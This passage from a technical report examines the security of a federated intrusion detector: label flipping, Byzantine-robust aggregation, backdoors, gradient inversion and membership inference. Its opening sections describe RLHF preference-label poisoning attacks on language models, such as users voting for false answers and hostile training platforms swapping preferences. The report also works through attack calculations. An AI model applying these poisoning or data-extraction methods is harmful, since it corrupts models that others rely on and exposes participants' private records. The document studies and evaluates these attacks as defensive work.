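Such a label often cannot be checked against any fact. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items in two datasets. The scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of these pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator rated the same polite reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Even if all three labels were signed, unaltered and honest, the developer could not learn from them what the annotator wanted.

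Users can also manipulate these labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) describes a simulated attack in which a user tells a model to flip a coin and give either a true or a false statement, then votes for the false one. After retraining on 100 such votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. The effect on facts was much weaker in open-ended answers, which contained false content only 16% of the time even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were poisoned. Signatures would not help, because a real user cast each vote on an answer the model really gave.

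Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an annotator who can change labels but not the answers being compared. They show how to replace a planned set of flips with a smaller set that has the same effect. In the one-weight detector, changing a label from 1 to 0 changes the gradient by 2x, so flipping one record with x = 2 does as much damage as flipping two with x = 1. An attacker can remove the most flips when the dataset has many more examples than the reward model has features, because many combinations of flips then have the same effect.

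The calculation assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset. This suggests a simple precaution of showing each labeller only their assigned items.

### Flipped labels in federated learning

The aggregator of the shared detector never sees labels. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AntiFLipper* that a participant that flips its labels can train normally and send an update of ordinary size. In the toy detector, a weight that started at 0.50 ended at 0.60 when an attack was labelled correctly and at 0.40 when its label was flipped. Both moves are 0.10, so the drafted import rule, which rejects moves of more than 0.2, would accept either.

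Rahman and colleagues propose AntiFLipper, a defence in which each participant tests the current shared model against its own labels and reports the accuracy. A participant with flipped labels should report low accuracy, because the model's predictions will not match those labels. But an honest participant with many difficult records will also report low accuracy.

Suppose the detector recognises 99% of benign connections and 80% of attacks. Half of the university's records are attacks, so it honestly reports

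0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895.

Only a tenth of the electricity company's records are attacks, and it has relabelled them all as benign. By its labels, the detector is right about 99% of the benign connections and about the 20% of attacks that it misses:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.911.

The dishonest company now looks better than the honest university. AntiFLipper corrects for this by comparing each participant's reported accuracy with the accuracy expected for its mix of labels. The university scores 0.895, as expected. The company claims to have only benign records, so it should score 0.99, but it falls short by 0.079. The server estimates the expected figures from all the participants' reports. It also checks whether the last layer of each update points in roughly the same direction as the others, and gradually reduces the influence of suspicious participants or excludes them.

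Rahman and colleagues tested this on small photographs in ten classes, divided among 20 participants. The attackers flipped labels by swapping them between paired classes. Unless otherwise noted in the table, 40% of participants were attackers, and they flipped all their labels and honestly reported their results on the flipped labels. "Faked reports" means the attackers reported results for their original labels instead.

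| Setting | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, AntiFLipper | Attackers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately uneven data, 10% attackers | 74.3% | 74.1% | All |
| Moderately uneven data | 44.2% | 72.0% | All |
| Moderately uneven data, a quarter of labels flipped | 73.6% | 72.1% | All |
| Moderately uneven data, faked reports | 44.2% | 72.0% | All |
| Very uneven data | 43.8% | 49.1% | 23 of 24 |
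| Very uneven data, faked reports | 43.8% | 43.1% | 1 of 24 |
| Very uneven data, no attackers | 57.6% | 54.3% | None present |

With 10% attackers, the flipped labels did almost no harm. This fits an argument cited by Nguyen and colleagues that averaging can dilute wrong labels until they hardly matter. Flipping a quarter of the labels also did little harm, and the defence lowered accuracy on balance because it discarded the attackers' correct labels too.

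The method fails when the data is very uneven and the attackers fake their reports. If the attackers hold most of the examples of a class, their own reports largely determine the expected accuracy for that class. Comparing the directions of updates doesn't help either, because honest updates already differ widely.

The three organisations may be close to this worst case, since each sees different attacks. There are also only three of them, whereas Rahman and colleagues tested groups of 20 and 100. In *BRFID* (2026), which covers an intrusion detector with three participants, a participant that flipped 60% of its labels lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The paper therefore suggests testing each participant's model on a shared set of labelled records, which would require the organisations to agree on records they are willing to share.

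### Requirements a laboratory can test

Because the aggregator may miss flipped labels, the organisations also need controls where the labels are made. A laboratory can test all of the following without knowing how the detector works.

| Requirement | Evaluator's test | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (the drafted FDP_DAU.2): one registered analyst or program signs each label | Submit labels signed with an unregistered key | A registered analyst who lies |
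| Separation of duties: nobody can approve their own label change, and staff who run the training cannot edit labels | Log in under each role and attempt the forbidden step | Two people who collude |
| Double labelling: two analysts judge each doubtful record without seeing each other's answer, and training stops if agreement falls below a set minimum | Enter conflicting labels, then try to view the other analyst's answers | Mistakes that both analysts make |
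| Control items: each analyst's work includes hidden records with known answers | Mislabel them and check that the product suspends the account | Lies about records unlike the control items |
| Signed changes: the product keeps the old label, the new label, the reason and both signatures | Edit a label directly in the database, then start training | A wrong change that someone approved |

Separation of duties matters most when another company runs the training. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a hostile training platform that swaps the preferred and rejected answers on chosen topics after the annotators have finished. The annotators' signatures would expose the swap, but only if someone other than the platform checks them.

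A product should not block every large change to labels, because some are improvements. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 25% of the labels in one preference dataset and 20% in another because they conflicted with a model's output, and training on the new labels gave better results. An evaluator should check that such a change requires approval and that the old labels remain available.

The minimum level of agreement has to suit the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that one labelling method matched the original human labels on 87% of objective comparisons but only 77% of subjective ones. Unclear instructions may also cause low agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), all three annotators agreed on 61% of correctness judgements, and clearer instructions raised this to 75%.

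For intrusion data, overall agreement can be misleading. If 95% of connections are benign, an analyst who marks everything "benign" without looking will agree with a careful colleague 95% of the time. The requirement should therefore be based on agreement only over records that at least one of them called an attack, where the careless analyst's agreement is zero.

Control items work well against careless or broadly dishonest analysts. An analyst who flips 5% of labels at random has about a 95% chance of getting at least one of 60 control items wrong. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that even annotators who passed attention checks gave inconsistent ratings, and they recommend showing some items twice. This would reveal unstable judgements, but not deliberately false labels that an annotator repeats consistently.

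### How many labels to re-check

Suppose an inspector picks 300 of the organisations' million labels at random and asks a trusted analyst to judge those records again. If an attacker has flipped 1% of all labels, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

This assumes that the trusted analyst recognises every flip. Accidental errors also make the result hard to interpret. If 3% of the labels are already wrong, the sample will contain about nine wrong labels without an attack and about twelve with one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The inspector would learn more by checking whether the errors come from one analyst or are concentrated in one kind of traffic.

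As with poisoned records, a random sample is likely to miss a few targeted flips. If the attacker flips only 500 labels, all for connections made by one attack tool, the chance of finding any of them falls to about 14%. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels. At that rate, a sample of 300 would miss every flip about 41% of the time.

The inspector can improve the odds of finding flipped labels by sampling each source of labels separately. If the analysts decided 20,000 doubtful cases by hand and all 500 flips are among them, a sample of 300 from those cases would almost certainly include at least one. The inspector should draw the sample only after the analysts have signed their labels, so that nobody can flip labels only in records that won't be checked.

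If a trusted analyst does not know where to look, a 95% chance of finding at least one flip among a million labels requires re-checking about 6,000 records if there are 500 flips and about 58,000 if there are 50. At a minute per record, the larger check would take about 970 hours, so the partition-and-vote bound may be more practical against so few flips.

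## Integrity of shared model updates

A participant can pass every check on its records and labels and still send the aggregator a bad update. The integrity of an update can mean that it arrives unaltered, or that the sender computed it honestly from unfalsified data. Standard security tools protect updates well in transit, but they don't prevent a dishonest participant from sending a bad one.

### Delivery and honest computation

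Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, distinguish outsiders, who can intercept, interrupt or modify messages, from insiders, who take part in the training. The drafted transit requirement covers outsiders who alter, insert or replay updates. To help meet it, each organisation can sign its update together with the round number and a hash of the weights it started from.

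A signature does not ensure that an update arrives. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the server treats a missing update as zero. An outsider who blocks a hospital's connection would then remove that hospital's data from the round without forging anything. The requirement should therefore state what the server does when an update is missing, such as pausing the round.

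A participant can submit a bad update by inventing its numbers or by running the training program correctly on poisoned data. Trusted hardware at the participant might rule out invented numbers, but it would not prevent training on poisoned data. The aggregator sees only the resulting update, and *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) points out that existing robust aggregation rules, which are meant to limit the harm from bad updates, use only the submitted numbers and not the data behind them.

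### Why plain averaging fails

Suppose a bank and a port join the three organisations, and each of the five sends the change it wants to make to the detector's single weight. The four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0. A criminal controls the electricity company's training server and sends −20. If all five count equally, the average is

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.0 − 20) / 5 = −3.2,

so the weight moves in the wrong direction. The median, the middle value when the five are sorted, is 1.0.

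Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single attacker can make the average equal any value the attacker chooses. Suppose there are five participants and the four honest updates total 4.0. To make the average −1, the attacker multiplies −1 by five and subtracts 4.0, then submits the result, −9. This works for any weighted average that gives the attacker a nonzero weight. The attacker must know the other updates to hit the target exactly, but a rough guess gets close because averaging divides any error in the guessed total by five.

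An attacker can damage a shared model without sending extreme values. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) divided a set of handwritten digits among 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. The two machines then trained normally. When the machines' updates were averaged, the accuracy of a simple model fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, compared with 87.2% when the median was used instead.

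### Four robust rules

Researchers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules replace the average of the updates with a calculation that a limited number of such participants cannot control.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. As long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious, the result for each weight lies within the range of the honest values. If two of the five participants send −20 and the others send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is 0.9. If a third also sent −20, the median would be −20. The median also counts each participant equally, so the electricity company gains nothing by exaggerating its number of records.

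The trimmed mean sorts the values for each weight, removes the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest. With k = 1, the server drops −20 and 1.1 from the original five values and gets (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 ≈ 0.97. The server has to choose k in advance, and k must be at least the number of attackers. If two participants send −20 and the server trims only one value from each end, the result is about −6.

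Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one whole update. For n participants of whom at most f are malicious, it works as follows:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. This is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

With five participants and one attacker, each update has two neighbours. An update of 1.0 has the other 1.0 and 0.9 as neighbours, so it scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and −20 scores about 878, so Krum selects 1.0.

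The restriction to near neighbours matters when attackers work together. A simpler rule would select the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker sends −20, and a second sends −4.25, which is the average of all five. The second attacker's total is about 331, while every honest update's total is at least 463, so the simpler rule would select −4.25.

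Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers. Krum can therefore tolerate one attacker among five participants, but none among three. With n = 3 and f = 1, it compares each update with zero neighbours, so every update gets the same score.

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server a small, clean "root dataset" of its own. In each round, the server trains on this data to get a reference update. It gives each participant a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the participant's update and the reference, and replaces negative scores with zero. It then scales every update to the length of the reference and averages them, weighted by trust score.

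Suppose a model has two weights and the reference update is (1, 0). An attacker sends (30, 40), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the reference, so its trust score is 0.6 and its scaled update is (0.6, 0.8). Another participant sends (2, 0), which gets a score of 1 and is scaled to (1, 0). The weighted average is (0.85, 0.30). The attacker still has some influence, but scaling up its update does not increase it.

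| Rule | Attackers tolerated among five | What the server needs | Main assumptions of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Two | Nothing extra | Gradients with limited variance and skew |
| Trimmed mean | One if k = 1, two if k = 2 | An upper limit on the number of attackers | Very large gradients are rare |
| Krum | One | An upper limit on the number of attackers | Honest updates with little random variation |
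| FLTrust | No fixed limit | A clean root dataset | A loss with a single, well-defined minimum; root data like the participants' data |

All four proofs also assume that the honest participants' data comes from the same source, which is not true of a hospital, a university and an electricity company. With five participants and one attacker, Krum's proof also requires the typical random error in an honest update to be less than about 24% of the true gradient's length, which becomes harder to satisfy as the gradient shrinks late in training. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median normally requires more than four times as many participants as the model has weights, even without attackers. With five participants, the median still stays between honest values, but this is a much weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

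A big model can also have a large total error even when each weight stays within the range of honest participants' values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of weights, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million weights.

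### Attacks that adapt to the rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can look for the most harmful update that the rule will accept. In 2020, Fang and colleagues developed a general method that estimates the direction in which honest training would move each weight, then searches for malicious updates that push the combined result as far as possible in the opposite direction. Cao and colleagues report that the version aimed at Krum raised a digit-recognition model's error rate from 10% to 90%.

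Colluding attackers can exploit a weakness in Krum by sending identical updates. In a small example, five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two attackers both send 0.85. Krum scores each update on its three nearest neighbours. Each attacker has the other as a neighbour at distance zero, which lowers its score to 0.005, while the best honest score is 0.015. Krum therefore selects 0.85, although the honest average is 1.0. The error is small here because there is only one weight. In a large model, honest updates differ in many directions, so attackers can move the selected update further from the honest average.

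Fang's method is one of several attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 attack that shifts each weight slightly away from the average of the honest updates, by an amount based on how much those updates normally vary. A stronger attack from 2021 searches for the largest harmful shift that the aggregation rule will accept. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack that does not require malicious participants to collude, and distinguishes attacks built for a particular rule from those that work without knowledge of it.

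FLTrust did better against an attack designed for it. Cao and colleagues adapted Fang's method to their own rule and gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, including every honest update. With 60% of participants malicious and a root dataset of only 100 examples, the digit-recognition model's error rate was 4%, the same as plain averaging achieved without an attack. But others have more motivation than a defence's designers to break it, so a certification laboratory should run its own search for attacks.

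### Honest outliers and false identities

Robust rules assume that honest updates resemble one another. Suppose five participants, one of them an attacker, send 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the attacker sent the 0, the server should use the honest average of 1. If the attacker sent one of the 1s, the honest average is 0.75. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that with f attackers among n participants, the worst-case error is at least f/(n − f) times the largest difference between honest updates, which is 0.25 in this example.

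In the first worked example, the honest gradients were −1, −0.5 and +0.5. Their median is −0.5, and it would be the same if the electricity company had sent +500 instead of +0.5. FLTrust would give the company a trust score of zero if the root data produced a negative gradient. Yet the company may be the only participant that sees attacks on industrial equipment, and the rule would then discard the knowledge that the company joined to contribute.

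Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 participants, with no attackers. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum reached 46.9%. Multi-Krum, a variant that selects several updates and averages them, reached 86.2%, so most of Krum's drop in accuracy probably comes from using one participant's update at a time.

The rules also rely on counting participants, which helps only if each one is separate. An attacker who registers six false participants alongside five honest ones controls the median. The three organisations can prevent this with a contract and one registered key each. A shared weakness is harder to rule out. If all three use training software from the same supplier, a criminal who breaks into the supplier controls every update, even though each organisation has its own key.

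### The Federated Art Chase experiments

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested poisoning and privacy leakage on the same system, which they built for a summer school in Paris in October 2026. They first trained an image-recognition model centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketch, such as circles, stars and donuts, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. Ten simulated participants then continued the training for 50 rounds, each using a different mix of between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches. They trained only the last layer, which has 12,810 of the model's 970,762 weights.

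In the label-flipping attack, malicious participants relabelled all their circles as donuts. In the backdoor attack, they added a small white pattern to 20% of their training sketches and labelled those as donuts. In both attacks, they then trained normally on the altered data and sent their real results. For FLTrust, the server kept 1,000 clean sketches from the central training.

Success in the table means the share of circles that the final model classified as donuts, or the share of other sketches that it classified as donuts with the pattern added.

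| Malicious participants | Share of all circles relabelled | Flipping success, averaging | Flipping success, FLTrust | Share of all sketches with the pattern | Backdoor success, averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
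| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Three participants who flipped labels did more harm than five because the three happened to hold most of the circles. The number of attackers is therefore a poor measure of the threat when participants hold different data. If the electricity company has nearly all the records of attacks on control equipment, it can mislabel almost that whole category by itself.

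The backdoor was also hard to notice. Even with all ten participants malicious, accuracy on ordinary sketches was 96.8% under averaging, less than one percentage point below the run without an attack. This model would probably pass a check like the drafted FDP_TRN_EXT.1. The same check would catch label flipping by all ten participants, which lowered accuracy to 87.9%.

FLTrust reduced the attackers' influence but never excluded any participant. Honest participants had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43, and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. With five backdoor attackers, the attackers' share of the combined update fell from 50.1% to 26.6%. FLTrust may only have delayed the backdoor, because its success rate was still rising when training stopped, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50. When every participant was malicious, FLTrust could do little more than redistribute weight among poisoned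 updates. Cao and colleagues' theorem holds for any number of attackers, but it only limits how far the weights can drift under its assumptions and does not guarantee a useful model.

Perifanis and Pavlidis also measured what a server could learn from the updates if it followed the protocol but examined everything it received. One participant trained for a single step on five sketches, each of a different kind. A simple rule applied to the update identified four of the five labels. A refined rule identified all five, but only when one of its settings was within a narrow range. The server could not recover the drawings. Its reconstructions looked like typical examples of each kind, and their pixel error relative to the originals was higher than that of a blank image.

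Combining updates hid the labels better. The server could account for 87.5% of the labels from one participant's update, 83.3% from two participants' combined update and 75.0% from five or ten. For five or ten, assuming equal numbers of each label would have accounted for 80.0%. Combining updates conflicts with most robust rules because they compare individual updates, though *ByzSecAgg* (2023) describes a way to use such a rule with secure aggregation.

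Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments are limited because they ran each setting once, drew the root data from the same source as the test images, and did not use attackers that adapt to FLTrust. The success rates under FLTrust are best read as those of an attacker who makes no effort to evade it.

### Is poisoning weak in practice?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers exaggerate the threat of poisoning by assuming that attackers control far too many devices. A quarter of the devices running Google's phone keyboard, for example, would be about 250 million. They think an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices, or take over the training software on at most 0.01%.

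At those rates, even plain averaging lost fairly little accuracy. On small photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with manipulated updates. The main reason is that the server picks only a few dozen of the many devices each round, so most rounds include no attacker. Robust rules usually kept the loss below one percentage point, even when 1% of devices were malicious.

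They also found that norm bounding, a simple rule that shrinks any update longer than a set limit, worked about as well as the complicated rules. With a limit of 1.5, the −20 in the five-participant example becomes −1.5, and the average is 0.5 instead of −3.2. The detector learns at half speed but in the right direction.

This argument is convincing for phones. For federations of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only poisoned data from the organisations' users and found no effect with 50 organisations. They dismissed the threat of manipulated updates without testing it, arguing that either an attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation and stay there for a long time, or partners would have to risk breaking a contract.

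This gives the three organisations little reassurance, because all of them take part in every round and one attacker makes up a third of the federation. Under plain averaging, a single update of −5.25 in the last round is enough to bring the shared weight to zero. The study covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy, whereas someone attacking an intrusion detector may want it to miss one particular tool. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite work in which simple label flipping planted a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

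Other researchers have since tested a poisoning attack, described in *BadSampler* (2024), within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues call practical. None of these experiments measures how often anyone attacks real federations.

### What a test must fix in advance

A requirement for the aggregation server could have two parts, again with an invented code:

> FDP_AGG_EXT.1.1: The TSF shall combine updates using *the coordinate-wise median, with one vote for each registered participant*.
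>
> FDP_AGG_EXT.1.2: With up to *[number]* of *[number]* participants under an attacker's control, the TSF shall keep *[metric]* within *[threshold]*.

The evaluator can test the first part of the requirement by sending the server 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −20 and checking that it returns 1.0. Testing the second part requires simulated attacks, and the result depends on conditions that the requirement must state before testing begins.

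| Condition | Possible choice for the five organisations | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | One, then two, including whoever holds most records of a rare attack | Three attackers can do more harm than five |
| Attacker's knowledge | The rule, the current weights and all honest updates | Attacks designed for a rule are stronger than general ones |
| Data split | Each organisation's own mix of traffic, also tested without attackers | Uneven data can make honest updates look malicious |
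| Metric | Missed attacks of the targeted kind, and accuracy on other traffic | Overall accuracy can hide a backdoor |
| Threshold | At most 2% backdoor success after 50 rounds, in each of ten runs | One run may be lucky, and damage can build up over time |

Almost any defence can look good against a weak attack. In *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino (2024) tested a method for removing bad participants. They simulated these participants by adding small random numbers to the models of two out of ten. This is a reasonable way to simulate a faulty machine, but not an attacker who tries to avoid detection. The method also relies on a loss that each participant calculates for itself, which an attacker could misreport. The test used handwritten digits, which Nguyen and colleagues warn can make a method seem to work more widely than it does.

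Shejwalkar and colleagues measured an attack's impact by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that was excellent in round 400 and useless in round 500 would count as almost unharmed. This metric is fair if the server can recognise and keep its best model, but the hospital's firewall will run whichever weights it receives last.

Whether a defense passes a test can depend entirely on the limit set for the backdoor's success rate. In the *Federated Art Chase* experiments, FLTrust kept this rate to 1.8% with three malicious participants and 4.0% with five. It would pass both tests with a limit of 5%, but fail the second with a limit of 2%.

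## Confidentiality of training data, labels and updates

Most robust aggregation rules work only if the aggregator can read each participant's update, but an update can reveal the traffic records used to compute it. These rules can therefore expose the records of a hospital that joined the federation to avoid sharing them.

A participant's confidential information can leak from storage or the network, from the updates it sends, and from the finished detector. Standard encryption protects storage and network traffic well. To test the drafted requirements for stored data and updates in transit, an evaluator copies the disk, records the network traffic and searches both for a known record. The search should include backups, debugging logs and temporary files left by preprocessing scripts. But encryption in transit protects an update only until the aggregator decrypts it. The aggregator also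 receives each participant's record count, which federated averaging requires.

### How a gradient reveals its input

Suppose the detector is a single linear unit with two inputs, the number of failed logins (x₁) and the megabytes received (x₂). The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds a bias, an adjustable number that does not depend on the input:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let e be the error, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as the output rises. A small increase in w₁ changes the output by x₁ times that increase, so the gradient for w₁ is e·x₁. Likewise, the gradient for w₂ is e·x₂. Increasing b raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient for b is e.

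If the hospital trains on one record and sends the weight gradients (2, 1) and the bias gradient 0.5, the aggregator can divide one by the other:

(2, 1) / 0.5 = (4, 2)

The record had four failed logins and two megabytes of traffic. The result is exact, and the aggregator did not have to guess anything.

The aggregator can also infer the label. Detectors commonly turn the output into a probability of attack and use a loss for which the error e equals that probability minus the label. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, an error of +0.5 is possible only if the label is 0, so the aggregator knows that the hospital labelled this record "benign".

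Training on several records at once mixes their gradients. Adding a second record, (1, 3), with an error of −0.3 makes the summed weight gradients (1.7, 0.1) and the summed bias gradient 0.2. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient then gives (8.5, 0.5), which resembles neither record. Keeping the batch size secret adds little protection, though. Bouros and Liavas (2026) report in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that moderately overestimating the batch size generally preserved or improved the quality of their reconstructions.

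Deeper networks also make the attack harder. Dividing the gradients of a later layer gives only that layer's inputs, which earlier layers computed from the record. In models with many classes, an attacker can separate the examples in a small batch more easily, because each class may have only one example that strongly affects its gradient. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) uses this method. The shared detector has only two labels, so the method would help much less.

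### Separating a batch again

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way to recover individual records from the combined gradients of a batch. The attack works on networks whose first layer is fully connected, so that every unit receives the whole record, and sets negative outputs to zero. A unit with a zero output contributes no gradient for that record. Among 1,000 units, some may respond to only one record in the batch, and dividing such a unit's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives that record exactly.

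The aggregator can then use each recovered record to expose another by subtracting the recovered record's contribution from another unit's gradients. Suppose one unit responds only to the record (4, 2), while another responds to both that record and an unknown one, and has the summed gradients (1.7, 0.1) and 0.2. The aggregator runs (4, 2) through its own copy of the model and finds that this record contributed (2, 1) and 0.5 to the second unit. Subtracting leaves (−0.3, −0.9) and −0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives the unknown record, (1, 3).

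The subtraction requires the record's label, so the aggregator tries each possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If none does, the candidate was a mixture and the aggregator discards it. The aggregator can therefore tell which reconstructions are genuine without seeing the originals.

The table gives the average share of each batch that an aggregator recovered by only reading a participant's gradient.

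| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Smartphone motion-sensor records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

An aggregator that also changed the biases before sending out the model was much better at recovering data. With one batch of similar data to guide the changes, it recovered all the sensor records from batches of up to 512.

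The conditions favour the attacker because the network has two layers and random starting weights, and the participant takes a single training step before reporting. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging with several local steps to future work. The hospital would be inside the tested range if it reported after every batch of 64 records, but far outside it if it took one step on all 600,000.

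Unusual examples were the easiest to recover. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 61 examples before it stalled, and most of them were atypical. In the hospital's data, atypical records might come from a rare attack or from the only medical device of its kind.

### Reconstruction under realistic conditions

To reconstruct a participant's training images from a deep image model's gradients, attackers mostly start from random noise, compute the gradient it would produce, and repeatedly adjust the image until its gradient resembles the participant's. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this on five modern image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker, including a batch of one image and its correct label. Only one model, Swin-T, leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image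 to the batch reduced its reconstructions almost to noise. They conclude that reconstructing images this way is improbable in modern systems tuned for performance.

An older network design leaked recognisable images, even from batches of 16. Valadi and colleagues caution that small networks for medical images resemble the designs they found vulnerable. They tested only images, and their conclusion does not cover attackers who have a generative model of similar data or who tamper with the shared model.

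These findings do not contradict the success of the subtraction attack, which targets a different kind of network. A detector for traffic records could easily start with a fully connected layer, since each record is a short list of numbers, so the results on image models give the hospital little assurance. Its attacker may also have more than one update to work with. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites attacks that accumulate leakage over several rounds, and the three organisations take part in every round.

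Many networks keep running averages of the values that pass through them, and participants may send these averages with their weights. A common rule is new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch average. If the aggregator sent out 5.0 and received 5.3, it can calculate the batch average as 10 × 5.3 − 9 × 5.0 = 8.0. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation to strengthen their attack. A confidentiality requirement should therefore cover everything a participant sends, because one that protects only "weights and gradients" would miss these averages.

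Uncertainty about leakage affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project ended without an extension. The project used tabular data, so the later experiments on images do not show whether the regulator was too cautious.

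### Membership inference and the finished detector

Even if nobody can reconstruct a record, membership inference may still reveal that a known record was in the training set.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, present membership inference as a game:

1. The attacker chooses all the training records but one, plus two candidates for the last place, A and B.
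2. The trainer tosses a coin, adds A or B accordingly, and trains the model.
3. The attacker examines the model and guesses which candidate the trainer added.

A random guess about whether a record was in the training set is right half the time. Real attacks do better because models often fit their training records more closely than new ones. If the detector is 99% confident about one record and 90% confident about a very similar one, the first is more likely to have been in the training set. Anyone with a copy of the detector, including the other participants, can try this.

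*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports that membership inference was 82% accurate against plain federated averaging. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training set, and is right about 82% of members and 82% of non-members. The attack correctly flags 82 members but also wrongly flags 1,782 non-members, so fewer than one in 20 flagged records is a member. A few unusual records may still be easy to identify with near certainty. An evaluator should therefore also report how many members the attack finds when it may wrongly flag only a small share of non-members, such as one in 1,000.

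Villa and colleagues argue that hiding every record completely would prevent a model from learning. If replacing any single record never made a detectable difference to the model, someone could replace the records one at a time until every "attack" label had become "benign" and vice versa, and the final model would still be indistinguishable from the original. The original therefore could not have learned to tell attacks from benign traffic.

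They suggest identifying the confidential information, then removing it before training, treating it differently during training, or keeping it out of the model's answers. The hospital could delete patients' addresses from its records if the detector works well enough without them.

### Secure aggregation

The available protections provide different guarantees. In *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often discuss differential privacy, isolation and cryptography as if they were on the same level.

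Secure aggregation lets the aggregator learn the sum of the updates but no single update. Suppose the hospital's update is 2, the university's is 5 and the electricity company's is 9. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One member adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Participant | Update | Hospital–university mask | Hospital–electricity mask | University–electricity mask | Sent |
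|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 2 | +7 | +4 | | 13 |
| University | 5 | −7 | | +3 | 1 |
| Electricity company | 9 | | −4 | −3 | 2 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The aggregator receives 13, 1 and 2, which again sum to 16. In practice the masks are very large and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Each message on its own is therefore equally likely to be any number below that limit and reveals nothing about the update.

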